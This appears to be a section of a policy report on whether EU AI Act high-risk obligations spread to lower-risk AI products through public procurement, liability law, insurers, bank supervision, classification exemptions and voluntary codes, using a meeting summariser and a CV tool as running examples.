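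The high-risk version rules out an additional fee for the extra work unless the parties agree otherwise or the clauses provide for one, as they do for audits. The light version has no such rule, so the main contract determines whether the company can charge extra. If the company charges the council separately for the technical file, the council has a reason to ask whether it needs one for its minutes.

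### From the council to other customers

The company may then extend the same treatment to every customer, depending on what the council demanded. The summariser's software, logs and technical file are much the same for all customers, so giving the law firm the existing file would take almost no extra work. Giving everyone a button for correcting summaries would be easier than withholding it from some customers, because the company would otherwise have to maintain a second version without it.

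Other clauses require the company to do separate work for each customer. At the council's request, the company must test the summariser in the council's own environment, help with an assessment of fundamental rights and explain how the system produced a particular output. The council can also have its data destroyed and ask for evidence of this. The law firm gets none of this unless it negotiates for it. Rules imposed by one buyer are therefore more likely to reach other customers as product features and documents than as services.

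The company could also sell a "public sector edition" with its own logs and documentation at a higher price. This would differentiate by customer, as many websites do with European visitors. It seems worthwhile only if the extra features cost a lot to run or public buyers will pay noticeably more.

### Green buildings in Californian cities

The best test of whether public purchasing rules change what private buyers do is a study of construction. Some Californian cities required their own new buildings to be green, but these rules did not bind private developers. In *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*, Simcoe and Toffel (2014) measured whether private developers still adopted LEED, a green-building standard run by the US Green Building Council.

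A city with environmentally minded residents may both pass such a policy and attract green private buildings, without one causing the other. *Public Procurement and the Private Supply of Green Buildings* (2012), an earlier version of the study, describes three methods that help with this problem. Matching compares cities that have a policy with similar cities that don't. Panel data follow the same cities over time, which reduces the influence of lasting differences between them. Instrumental variables use an outside factor that makes a policy more likely but should affect private construction only through that policy.

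Simcoe and Toffel found that the municipal rules increased private adoption of LEED. NBER's *Public Procurement and the Private Supply of Green Buildings* adds that the rules also led suppliers to invest in green building expertise. This may help explain the increase. An architect who learns the standard for a city library can also apply it to a private office block, so private developers can find expertise more easily.

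The same could happen with AI if councils regularly demanded risk assessments for summarisers. The supplier's staff would get quicker at writing them, which would lower c in the cost formula. The study is encouraging because private developers could choose whether to adopt LEED, so their adoption looks voluntary, unlike its use in the city's own contracts.

The effect will probably be weaker for AI, however. The Californian cities had policies for their buildings in general, while the EU clauses are optional for each purchase. LEED also gave everyone a defined standard, whereas two councils can attach the same AI clauses and fill in the annexes quite differently. Construction is fairly local, so one city can be an important customer for nearby architects and builders. One city's demands matter less to a software company that may sell across the whole EU.

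Private demand may also differ. A green building can save its owner money on energy and help attract tenants. A law firm would gain something from a more accurate summariser, but probably very little from a longer technical file. The size of the effect on buildings is therefore a poor guide to its size for AI, even if the direction is the same.

The study shows that a rule for public buyers can influence private buyers of a similar product, but it does not test whether public buyers will first extend strict rules from CV tools to summarisers.

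### Private buyers

Private companies can copy the EU clauses too. According to datenrecht.ch, a Swiss site on data law, the commentary advises organisations outside the public sector to assess whether each clause is appropriate rather than adopt them all wholesale.

Claims that companies already use the EU's model clauses in private contracts are hard to check. Wall, in *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement*, writes that the clauses are "rapidly becoming a reliable source of best practice standards" for private contracts. The Oregon State Bar's guide uses nearly the same words, but Wall, a lawyer in private practice, wrote that too. The guide cites law firms that consider the clauses useful for private customers but names no company that has adopted them. Lawyers who advise on contracts also stand to benefit somewhat if companies believe their contracts need more clauses.

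Many large buyers send suppliers a questionnaire before agreeing a contract. A bank might ask every software supplier whether its product uses AI, what data trained the model, how the supplier tests for bias and who can switch the system off. Such a questionnaire can unintentionally spread practices designed for high-risk AI to lower-risk products. If the bank's compliance team wrote it with credit scoring in mind, a company selling a summarisation tool has to answer the same questions about bias tests as a credit-scoring firm.

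A bank can avoid this by first asking a few questions about how the product will be used, and sending the longer form only for sensitive uses. Many organisations do similar screening before a data protection impact assessment. Companies rarely publish their questionnaires, so it is unclear how many distinguish between risk levels, or whether those that do use the Act's categories.

The published legal advice favours distinguishing between uses. Wall thinks even the light clauses may be "overkill" in many cases. In his example, a marketing department uses AI to write content without personal data, and the worst likely outcome is a poor campaign. Most of the clauses would then be irrelevant or already covered by a normal software contract. He sees a better case for them when a system builds behavioural profiles of people.

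One of Wall's examples is a system that forecasts demand or stock levels. It is not high-risk under the Act, but a bad forecast could cost the buyer a lot of money. Wall suggests that such a buyer might want much of the light version and perhaps even a conformity assessment before delivery, which only the high-risk version includes. A private buyer's idea of risk can therefore differ a lot from that of the legislators, who were concerned with harm to health, safety and fundamental rights. A retailer, for example, is mainly concerned with running out of stock.

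Buyers' incentives affect which requirements will spread through private purchasing. Buyers have a strong interest in accuracy, security and confidentiality because they suffer when these fail. They have less reason to pay for bias tests that mainly protect other people, unless they fear legal trouble or bad publicity. A law firm would probably check where an AI summariser stores recordings long before it asked how well the tool understands clients with strong accents.

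Suppliers may also be able to satisfy buyers without changing much. Wall notes that a vendor can meet cybersecurity demands with its existing security terms and offer its ISO 9001 certificate as evidence of quality management. Its existing data protection agreement may cover much of the rest. This is efficient if the existing measures are good, but it makes a completed questionnaire weak evidence that the rules have spread, because the supplier may have described what it was already doing before the Act.

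Some private contract terms could become stricter without anyone rewriting them. The Society for Computers and Law has published AI clauses that, according to Sanchez-Graells, include a duty to return to an earlier version if the AI malfunctions. Many of the obligations in these clauses refer to "Good Industry Practice" instead of a fixed requirement. If most suppliers of summarisers began to keep logs and publish error rates, a customer with such a contract could argue that its supplier must do so too. But a supplier whose competitors document nothing can argue that it has met the industry standard.

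## Liability law, insurers and supervisors

Courts can have to decide what counts as good practice even when no contract mentions it. Suppose a hospital ward uses the meeting summariser to record a case discussion. The summary gives the wrong dose of a drug, and a nurse who relies on it harms a patient. If the patient sues the software company for negligence, the court has to decide what a careful company would have done. No law lists the tests that a meeting summariser needs. The patient's lawyer could cite the AI Act's high-risk requirements, the most detailed official description of careful AI development, to argue that the company should have set a maximum error rate and tested against it.

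This argument is stronger if the company also sells the CV tool, because the lawyer can then show that the company had the knowledge and staff to run such tests but ran them on only one of its products. A company that sells only a summariser could more easily reply that such testing is unusual for office software.

The company with both products can still reply, with good reason, that legislators decided which uses needed these safeguards and left summarisers out. In negligence cases, courts commonly weigh the burden of a precaution against the probability and seriousness of the harm, so they may well expect fewer precautions for a summariser. For similar reasons, following the high-risk rules voluntarily may not protect the company much. For example, it could write a complete technical file and still have failed to test the summariser on drug names.

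Detailed records can also help the patient's case. If the company's risk assessment records that the summariser confuses similar drug names, and a manager postponed the fix, the patient can use it to prove that the company knew about the problem, instead of having to prove that it should have known. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the company to write less down. But records are useful to a company that fixes the problems it finds, so fear of negligence claims favours real safeguards over paperwork. Compliance costs have the opposite effect, because paperwork is cheaper to extend than testing.

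The high-risk duties do not apply yet, so courts have had little occasion to rule on any of this.

### The revised Product Liability Directive

Under product liability, unlike negligence, a manufacturer has to pay for damage caused by a defective product however careful it was. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces the EU's product liability rules from 1985. According to the European Parliament's summary, it applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and it extends the definition of a product to software. *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (Pliauskaite, 2024) lists stand-alone software, software as a service and AI systems among the products the directive covers.

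Most of the directive's rules apply to the summariser in the same way as to the CV tool:

| Rule | Effect | Does it depend on the AI Act's categories? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software as a product | The company is liable as a manufacturer | No |
| Disclosure of evidence | Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to hand over relevant evidence | No |
| Presumed defect: no disclosure | The court presumes a defect if the company withholds that evidence | No |
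| Presumed defect: broken safety rule | The court presumes a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | Partly, since Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act are mandatory only for high-risk systems |
| Presumed defect: obvious malfunction | The court presumes a defect if an obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the damage | No |
| Presumed causation | The court presumes that a proven defect caused the damage if it is of a kind typical of that defect | No |
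| Complex cases | If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect or causal link is likely | No |

The company can rebut each of these presumptions. A claimant could cite a breach of Article 15 in a claim over a high-risk system, but not in one over the summariser. The other presumptions still give the company a reason to test the summariser, because it will need evidence to rebut them. The tests help only if they show that the product was safe, since taking care is no defence.

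The directive may matter little for office software, however, because it compensates only individuals and only for some kinds of damage. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data, with exceptions for property and data used for professional purposes. An applicant whom the CV tool unfairly rejects has no claim, because discrimination and purely financial losses do not count on their own. A business that loses a contract because of a bad summary has no claim either. The injured patient could claim, although the company might argue that a wrong summary is only information, which the directive does not treat as a product.

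Product liability therefore gives companies a stronger reason to be careful if they make lower-risk AI that can injure consumers, such as a companion chatbot that worsens a user's mental illness. These companies have the most to gain from risk assessments and robustness tests, whether or not they also sell high-risk systems.

The European Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, which would have made some negligence claims easier. Its disclosure rule covered only systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk, and courts would have presumed a causal link more readily for those systems than for others. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement. National law therefore still largely governs negligence claims over AI, and judges may consult or ignore the high-risk requirements in a case about a lower-risk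 system such as a summariser.

### What insurers exclude

An insurer could make a company apply strict rules to its lower-risk systems by asking how it tests and oversees every AI product and charging more for poor answers. If the insurer instead refused to cover AI at all, the company would have to pay any damages itself, which would raise L in the cost formula, but no insurer would check its safeguards.

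Exclusions are the better documented of the two. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, has offered clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader clause that excludes almost any use of AI from some management and professional liability policies.

These exclusions do not follow the EU's risk categories. An exclusion for generative AI would affect the summariser but might not affect a high-risk credit-scoring system built on ordinary statistics. To buy back cover for its summariser, a company might have to show how it tests for invented statements, although the AI Act does not require such a test.

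It is unclear how often insurers set such conditions. They rarely publish their questionnaires, and an insurer that asks about AI governance may not use the answer to set the premium.

### Model-risk guidance at American banks

Supervisors can also push firms to do more than a rule requires. The best-documented case is SR 11-7, the US guidance on model risk, which is the risk of harm from wrong or misused quantitative models. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued it in April 2011.

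The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) calls for careful testing, documentation and "effective challenge", which means criticism by informed people with enough independence and influence to get a model changed. Much of this resembles the AI Act's high-risk requirements. The guidance covered every bank the two agencies supervised, but allowed a community bank with a few moderately complex models to do much less than a large one. The strictest reading of the guidance spread to small banks, but they were always within its scope, whereas the summariser is outside the high-risk category.

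The clearest example is annual validation. In its letter *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the Federal Reserve asked banks to review each model at least once a year to see whether it was working and whether existing checks were sufficient. Such a review can be short. The guidance that the letter accompanied separately described full validation at some fixed interval as generally good practice. Some banks seem to have combined the two and concluded that they needed a full validation every year.

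In *Model Risk Management* (2025), a clarification for banks with up to $30 billion in assets, the OCC acknowledged that even small, simple banks had run full annual validations. Some had set up in-house modelling teams in case a supplier's model failed, whether or not their risks justified it. The OCC said that its guidance did not require annual validation, but it did not estimate how many banks had misread the guidance.

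The guidance was not legally binding, but banks had reason to take it seriously. The GAO's *Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* (2019), a legal opinion by Congress's audit office, concluded that the guidance was still a rule that the Federal Reserve should have submitted to Congress, because it had a "substantial impact" on banks. The GAO based this conclusion on the text of the guidance and did not measure what banks had done.

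Trade publications also raised expectations. In 2017 the FDIC, which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks, adopted the guidance. The ABA Banking Journal (2017) predicted that supervisors would eventually expect a suitable framework at every bank with more than $1 billion in assets. It advised banks to put someone in charge of model risk, write a policy and list all their models. A bank that followed this advice could have adopted much of the framework before an examiner asked for it.

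### Whether examiners or banks drove it

The most direct evidence on examiners comes from letters that banking associations sent to regulators in June 2021. The regulators had asked how the guidance affected software banks use to detect money laundering and enforce sanctions. Some of this software is simple, such as a program that compares customers' names with a sanctions list.

The Bank Policy Institute (2021), which represents large banks, reported that examiners had directed some members to apply the guidance "to the letter" to these tools. Rowe and Strand (2021), writing for the American Bankers Association, described one bank whose examiners expected it to validate each of the roughly 60 rules in its monitoring system. They also described a bank whose examiners decided that sanctions screening was a model but that the program for rating customers' risk was not, although screening mostly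 applies fixed rules.

The extra work also seems to have done little good. According to Rowe and Strand, no banker could name a case in which the additional layers of review had found a problem. Several had delayed or abandoned changes to their software because they were unsure whether the changes would trigger a new review. Such delays could make a bank less safe, because the software has to keep up with criminals.

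These associations lobby for lighter supervision, so they have an interest in blaming examiners. The ICBA (2021), which represents community banks, wrote that many of its members did not use advanced models and that those that did typically had at least $5 billion in assets. Its letter contained no complaint about examiners. The evidence of pressure from examiners is therefore stronger for anti-money-laundering software than for annual validation at small banks.

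Banks contributed as well. The Bank Policy Institute expected the "most risk-averse firms" to keep treating the guidance as binding. Some larger banks told Rowe and Strand that they applied equivalent policies to systems that were not models. The 2011 guidance had already recommended "a rigorous control process" for some tools outside its definition of a model, so this spread may not have been entirely voluntary.

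In its 2025 clarification, the OCC wrote that the guidance "has been understood" to be prescriptive, but did not say by whom. It promised not to criticise a bank solely for the frequency or scope of its validations, provided the bank had chosen them reasonably, and to repeat this to its examiners. Those promises suggest that the OCC thought examiners were part of the problem. Examiners probably drove a good deal of the spread, but nobody seems to have measured their share.

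### After the 2026 revision

In April 2026 the federal banking agencies replaced the 2011 guidance on model risk management. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the new version is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes simple spreadsheet calculations, most software that follows fixed rules, and generative and agentic AI. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a law firm memo, says the changes give banks more flexibility in managing model risk.

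Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), examiners will no longer criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, although supervisors can still act against unsafe practices. For models that matter little to the bank, it may only need to list them and watch for changes in their performance or importance.

Since this revision, examiners have stopped expecting small banks to run full annual validations, and it is too early to tell whether the banks will keep running them. If they do, they presumably find the validations useful. Otherwise, supervision was probably the main reason they ran them.

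Supervisors have begun to ask about newer kinds of AI. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) reported in June that questions about AI had become part of routine bank examinations. The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* added that regulators were not yet prescribing how banks should use it. In September, the umbrella group for state regulators published questions and risk tiers for examiners (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks.

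The OCC (2026) has since published its own framework for examiners, mainly about generative and agentic AI. It bases the strength of controls on the possible consequences of a failure, not on how advanced the technology is. A simple program that can start payments may need stricter controls than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents. This should protect a tool such as a meeting summariser from excessive demands. But supervisors were also meant to adjust their expectations to the risk under the 2011 guidance, and the strict reading still spread.

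Something similar could happen in European finance. The AI Act generally gives financial supervisors responsibility for the high-risk AI that banks use in their financial services, such as credit scoring. An official who has just inspected a bank's credit-scoring system might ask the same questions about its meeting summariser, and the bank might pass them on to the company that supplies it. Most of that company's other customers have no supervisor who visits regularly, so this pressure is likely to be much weaker outside finance and other closely supervised industries.

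## Keeping systems out of the high-risk category

A software company has some control over whether its product is high-risk, because under the AI Act that depends largely on the purpose the provider gives it. The heavier the duties for high-risk systems, the more a company gains by keeping its products out of that category.

The savings from keeping a system out of the high-risk category depend on whether the company already has other high-risk systems. The company in the earlier cost example had five, so keeping a sixth out of the category would save it about €28,000. A company with none would save far more, because its first high-risk system would also bring organisation-wide costs, such as a quality management system. The incentive is therefore strongest for small companies with a single borderline product.

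Keeping a system out of the high-risk category also stops strict practices from spreading to a company's other systems. If a small company removes the ranking function from its CV tool to avoid the category, it never hires the compliance staff or builds the logging service that it might later have used for its meeting summariser too.

### The steps in Article 6(3)

Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a system even though its use is on the Annex III list. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how. The Commission published them in May 2026, after the Act's 2 February deadline (datalawgy, *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, 2026). According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026* (2026), the Commission has promised a final version by the end of the year.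 The guidelines are not binding, but national authorities will probably use them as a starting point.

The provider first checks whether the system's intended purpose is on the Annex III list at all. A system on the list can still escape the category if its purpose is one of the following:

- A narrow procedural task, such as detecting duplicate documents or sorting school applications by the year group applied for.
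- Improving the result of work that a person has already finished, such as polishing a text without changing its conclusion.
- Detecting patterns in past decisions or departures from them, such as inconsistencies in a teacher's marking. The system must not replace or influence the original judgement without proper human review.
- Preparing for an assessment, for example by indexing files or finding the legal provisions that apply to a benefit claim.

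Meeting one of these conditions is enough, and the provider does not have to show separately that the system poses no significant risk. But the European Commission wants all four read narrowly, so that a system qualifies only if it does not materially influence the decision. A provider can't exempt a ranking tool just by having a recruiter approve each ranking. It also can't exempt the tool by splitting it into modules that look harmless, because the draft treats modules that work together for a high-risk purpose as one system.

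A system that profiles people cannot use the exemption, whatever its task. Profiling means automated use of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their performance, reliability or behaviour. In one of the Commission's examples, a tool that looks for inconsistencies in a firm's hiring decisions could meet the third condition, but it stays high-risk because it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

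The provider decides, without outside approval, whether its system stays out of the high-risk category. Before sale, it must document the system's purpose, why the system is on the Annex III list, which condition for exemption applies and why, and why the system does no profiling. It must also register the system in the EU database. These duties start with the other Annex III duties on 2 December 2027. If an authority finds that a provider misclassified a system to avoid the rules, it can fine the provider and order it to comply.

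The Commission proposed abolishing registration for exempted systems, but the legislators kept it in the Digital Omnibus, where the European Union calls it "crucial" for market surveillance and public accountability. They shortened the entry, so a provider no longer has to summarise its grounds for the exemption or list the countries where it sells the system, but it must still name the condition it relies on. A competitor or journalist will therefore be able to see that a company claims its system performs a "narrow procedural task", but only authorities can demand the reasoning.

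A provider that concludes its system isn't on the Annex III list at all doesn't have to write such an assessment or register the system. It therefore has a reason to argue that its product is not a recruitment tool, rather than that it is a harmless recruitment tool.

### A tool that reformats applications and one that ranks them

Suppose the company sells two versions of its CV tool. The basic version puts every application into the same layout, and the full version also ranks the applicants. Both analyse job applications, so both initially fall under Annex III.

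The basic version only prepares the material for a recruiter. It uses personal data but doesn't evaluate anyone, so it isn't profiling. The company can write its assessment, register the tool and sell it without meeting Articles 9 to 15. The full version evaluates candidates and influences who gets an interview, so it meets none of the four conditions. It also very probably counts as profiling.

The draft guidelines also deal with tools between these two:

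| What the tool does | Classification in the draft |
| --- | --- |
| Arranges the contents of CVs in a database that recruiters can search | Exempt |
| Checks an applicant's bar membership against an official register | Exempt |
| Writes a job description from skills that a recruiter has chosen | Exempt |
| Writes a job description and chooses the required skills itself | High-risk |
| Finds candidates who match a recruiter's criteria and produces a shortlist | High-risk |
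| Scores applicants' answers and ranks them | High-risk |
| Helps applicants tailor their own CVs | Not on the Annex III list |

Some of these distinctions are slight. A recruiter who searches the database for five years' nursing experience and gets 12 CVs out of 400 has something very like a shortlist. A provider that wants the exemption will describe this as a search function, using whatever wording a compliance checker accepts.

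Avoiding the high-risk category does not always harm applicants. If the company removes the ranking function, software no longer ranks them, and the law has reduced the risk without anyone writing a technical file. If the company only renames the function, the software still ranks applicants, but without the safeguards required for high-risk systems.

### Disclaimers and admissions

The meeting summariser could end up in the high-risk category because its stated purpose is too broad. If a provider presents a system as useful for almost everything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of the system's purpose, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. Customers could easily use a summariser marketed "for every meeting" to assess people in job interviews.

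The company could apply the high-risk requirements to the summariser, or it could state that the summariser is not for assessing job applicants, which is far cheaper. A line in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertisements show a job interview, but putting the statement in all the product's materials costs little. An employer that uses the summariser to rank candidates anyway then takes on the provider's duties. The company would normally have to help that employer by handing over documentation, but Article 25 exempts it if it clearly specified that the summariser must not become a high-risk system. The disclaimer therefore removes one of the company's reasons to write documentation for the summariser.

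A company might also worry that doing more than the law requires looks like an admission that its system is high-risk. If the summariser has a full technical file, an authority could ask why an ordinary office tool needs one. This argument is legally weak, because classification depends on the system's purpose, not on how carefully the provider works, and Article 95 expressly encourages companies to apply high-risk requirements to other systems.

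The file's contents could be a bigger problem. Under the Act, a system's intended purpose depends on its technical documentation as well as its instructions and marketing. If the file lists candidate assessment among the summariser's uses, it could help make the summariser high-risk. Recording this use as foreseeable misuse would be safer, because that is by definition outside the intended purpose. A cautious lawyer may still find it simplest to advise against writing the file. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens.

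### How many systems are hard to classify

appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in business, tried to classify 106 AI systems under the drafts of the Act in *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023). The systems were public examples from ten business functions, such as marketing and human resources. appliedAI classed 19 (18%) as high-risk, 44 (42%) as lower-risk and 42 (40%) as unclear, and thought that one might be prohibited. Nine of the ten human resources systems were high-risk and 13 of the 14 marketing systems were lower-risk, but seven of the ten in accounting and finance were unclear.

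The 40% figure is probably too high under current law. The study's discussions with EU institutions suggested that most of the unclear cases could be lower-risk. The 2023 classifications also did not account for the exemptions in Article 6(3), according to the appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risk Classification Database*.

The appliedAI Institute for Europe's 2026 study, *Risky Business or Safe Bets*, covers 628 German AI start-ups and 2,451 uses of their products. A language model classified each use from public descriptions, and lawyers reviewed the results. The study could not classify 69 start-ups (11%). Of the other 559, 25.4% had at least one high-risk use, 26.3% had transparency duties at most and 48.3% had neither. If the 69 are included, the high-risk share could be anywhere from 23% to 34%. This range is well above the Commission's estimate of 5–15%, but the two are not directly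 comparable, because the study counted each start-up by its riskiest use, while the Commission estimated a share of all AI applications.

The share of unclear cases is much smaller than in 2023. This doesn't show that the law has become clearer, because the samples and methods differ and the institute finished its work before the draft guidelines came out.

In both studies, outsiders classified the systems, so neither shows what companies decide when their own money is at stake. Some companies will also misclassify systems by accident. The *Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act* (2023) found that only the computer scientists on its team recognised some systems as high-risk, and only the legal scholar recognised others. A start-up without a lawyer could easily miss the second kind.

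The law firm McCann FitzGerald writes in its *Employment Spotlight* that many organisations have looked to Article 6(3) as a possible way out of the high-risk category, and warns that the draft guidelines offer them limited relief. This is the firm's impression, not a count. From December 2027, researchers could compare the exemptions in the EU database with their own classifications, although the database won't include the providers' reasoning.

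### Staying small to avoid an audit

Evidence from company accounting shows that firms will take steps to stay under a regulatory threshold. The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires listed companies to assess their internal financial controls and have an auditor check them. The US securities regulator repeatedly postponed these duties for companies whose publicly held shares were worth less than $75 million. In 2010, Congress permanently exempted such companies from the auditor's check.

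In a 2009 study, Feng Gao, Joanna Shuang Wu and Jerold Zimmerman compared small companies that benefited from the postponement with a control group. The small companies invested less, paid out more cash to shareholders, reduced the number of shares held by outsiders, disclosed more bad news and reported lower earnings. All of this tends to hold down the value of a company's publicly held shares. A struggling company might also invest less and earn less, but it would be less likely to pay out extra cash, so it is more plausible that the companies were deliberately keeping that value down.

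These companies seem to have given up some growth to avoid the rules. A software provider can often stay out of the high-risk category more cheaply, by dropping a feature or changing its marketing. But some features are too valuable to drop. Many employers buy a CV tool because it ranks applicants, so a vendor that removes the ranking may lose those customers.

### New York City's hiring law

Anyone can check the $75 million threshold, but employers judge for themselves whether New York City's Local Law 144 covers their tools. The law, enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to have them audited every year for race and gender bias and to publish the results. It covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, a score that is one of several criteria meets this test if the employer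 gives it more weight than any other. Applicants don't know how much weight the employer gives the score.

For a 2024 study, Lucas Wright and co-authors had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 (under 5%) and the required notices to applicants from 13. The other employers may have broken the law, used no such tools, or decided that theirs were not covered. Outsiders can't tell which, a situation Wright and co-authors call "null compliance".

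The audits divided the rate at which a tool selected people from each group by the rate for the most favoured group. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, the minimum under a common rule of thumb in discrimination cases. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have decided that the law didn't apply to them.

Enforcement did little to correct this. The city relied largely on complaints and received two in the first two years. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's enforcement department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors found 17 potential cases among the same companies.

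The AI Act should do better than New York's law in one respect, because a provider that uses Article 6(3) has to register its claim in a database, where an authority can see it and ask for the assessment. But if a provider decides that its system was never on the Annex III list, the database will have no record of that decision, just as most New York employers' websites have no bias audit.

### When doubt makes companies cautious

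An unclear border could also help strict rules spread, if companies treat doubtful systems as high-risk to be safe. In its 2023 study, appliedAI assumed that they would mostly do this. But it also reported feedback from vendors that customers were very reluctant to use AI that might be high-risk, so doubt about a product's category can also stop it from selling.

The figures from the earlier cost example help show when strict treatment saves a company money. Suppose a borderline system has a 40% chance of being high-risk, strict treatment costs an extra €28,000, and a misclassification costs €200,000 if discovered. If an authority were certain to notice a misclassification, the expected loss from treating the system as lower-risk would be €80,000, so strict treatment would be cheaper. If the authority noticed only one misclassified system in ten, the expected loss would be €8,000, and the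 company would save money by forgoing strict treatment. The two options cost the same when the chance of discovery is 35%.

For a small company without a quality management system, complying just in case could cost more than €200,000, which is more than it would lose in total if it were caught not complying. The company would be more likely to redesign the product, add a disclaimer or abandon the product than to comply.

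Experience with other rules fits this. American banks, whose examiners visited regularly and could disagree with them, validated models more often than the guidance required. New York's employers made their own decisions, and hardly anyone checked. As Sanchez-Graells feared, public buyers are in a similar position when they can choose the light contract clauses for a borderline system. A borderline AI tool is therefore more likely to get strict treatment if a bank's own developers built it than if a start-up sells it to small employers.

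Companies that are unsure whether their system is high-risk also have more reason to take cheap precautions, such as keeping logs and a short technical file, than to meet the full set of requirements. Clearer guidelines would reduce this uncertainty and make it easier to challenge false claims that a system is not high-risk, but they would also show companies whose systems only just qualify as high-risk which feature to remove.

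## Voluntary codes and what organisations do with lower-risk AI so far

A company whose product is not classified as high-risk can still adopt some of the high-risk rules through a voluntary code of conduct under Article 95. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have adopted such a code, so the early evidence on lower-risk AI comes from a pledge scheme, a few surveys and some government registers.

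### No codes of conduct yet

The Portuguese government's list of instruments under the Act, *Secondary Legislation / Implementing Acts*, gives publication dates for two codes of practice, the later published on 10 June 2026. Its entry on Article 95 explains the purpose of codes of conduct but doesn't name any. One national list isn't enough to show that no code of conduct has been adopted, but there is no sign of one elsewhere either.

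The two codes of practice differ from codes of conduct because they help companies meet binding duties. One is for providers of general-purpose models, and the other covers the marking and labelling of AI-generated content. If the software company signed the second code for its meeting summariser, it would be working out how to comply with Article 50 and would not be voluntarily adopting any of the requirements in Articles 9 to 15.

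A company could also have a code of conduct that nobody outside it knows about. Article 95, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces in its current form, contains no approval procedure or public register, and it lets a single provider write a code for a single system. A company could therefore call a two-page internal policy a code of conduct, and that would be hard to dispute.

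The GDPR sets stricter rules for codes of conduct than Article 95 of the AI Act does. A regulator has to approve each code, and an accredited body has to monitor the private companies that join. In return, a company can use its membership to help show that it complies with the law. Even so, by mid-2021, three years after the GDPR began to apply, regulators had approved only two EU-wide codes, both for cloud services. Article 95 makes a code much easier to write but gives companies less reason to write one. The legal scholar Lee Bygrave subtitled a talk on the subject "a case of no sticks, no carrots?", according to the University of Oslo's *Regulation of "low-risk" AI systems under the forthcoming AI Act* (2024).

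Timing probably matters too. A trade association that wanted a light version of the accuracy requirement for office software would naturally start from the harmonised standard on accuracy, which isn't finished, so waiting for it would be reasonable.

Gille, Tropmann-Frick and Schomacker (2024), in *Balancing public interest, fundamental rights, and innovation*, examine how the Act governs everyday AI that can do only limited harm. They reconstruct the legal rules for codes of conduct and consider what this approach means for ethics and trustworthiness. They compare the approach with the EU's stated goal of a market-oriented balance between innovation, fundamental rights and the public interest. Their case study is an assistive application that simplifies language.

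A tool that simplifies text is a good test of the voluntary approach. Suppose it simplifies a letter from a benefits office and leaves out the deadline for an appeal. Readers use the tool because the original is too difficult, so they are unlikely to spot the mistake. A code could ask providers to test the tool on official letters and to link each simplified sentence to the original. The people who would benefit most from such a code would not normally draft it, although Article 95 allows civil society groups to take part.

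The Commission must evaluate the impact and effectiveness of these codes by 2 August 2028, and every three years after that. The first deadline falls only eight months after the duties for Annex III systems begin, and on the same day the duties for Annex I systems begin. If there are still no codes by then, the evaluation can only report that none exist. National authorities have to give the Commission information if it asks, but nobody has to collect any from the companies.

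### The AI Pact

The AI Pact, the European Commission's scheme for early preparation, is the closest thing to a code in operation. Any organisation can join its network, which offers webinars and a place to compare experiences. Companies can also sign pledges, which the Commission describes as not legally binding. The first companies signed on 25 September 2024. By December 2025 the pact had 3,265 members and more than 230 pledgers, according to the Commission's *AI Pact marks one year of progress on trustworthy AI in Europe* (2025).

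Every pledger commits to adopting an AI governance strategy, mapping the systems likely to be high-risk, and promoting AI literacy among staff. The strategy and the literacy work could easily cover the summariser. Mapping is a way to find high-risk systems such as the CV tool, and it belongs under sorting in the cost formula. None of these commitments requires a company to apply any of Articles 9 to 15 to a lower-risk system.

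The optional pledges come closer, since they include human oversight and risk mitigation. It is hard to tell how many companies have acted on them, because the European Commission describes the results in three different ways. In its anniversary article, it wrote that more than half of the signatories had "gone beyond their commitments" with measures such as stronger human oversight. On the pact's main page, it says that over half have pledged additional commitments, but not whether they kept them. *AI Pact pledgers' achievements* reports that the majority went beyond the core pledges by contributing to training materials, helping smaller firms and adapting their GDPR processes. All three accounts may be true, but only the first is evidence that any signatory changed how it oversees an AI system.

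The Commission had received 105 progress reports by then, from fewer than half of the signatories. The remaining reports were due 12 months after each company joined. The Commission nevertheless stated that all signatories had started internal processes to meet the core commitments. The companies wrote the reports themselves, and there seems to be no published outside check on them.

Outsiders can at least partly check pledges like these. In 2025, Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani used companies' disclosures to score 16 AI companies on their voluntary commitments to the White House from 2023 onwards. The average score was a little over half of the maximum, and 11 companies scored zero on protecting their model weights, the files that contain a trained model. A low score may mean that a company did the work but didn't disclose it, which is quite likely for security.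 Even so, scoring AI Pact signatories this way would be more informative than counting them.

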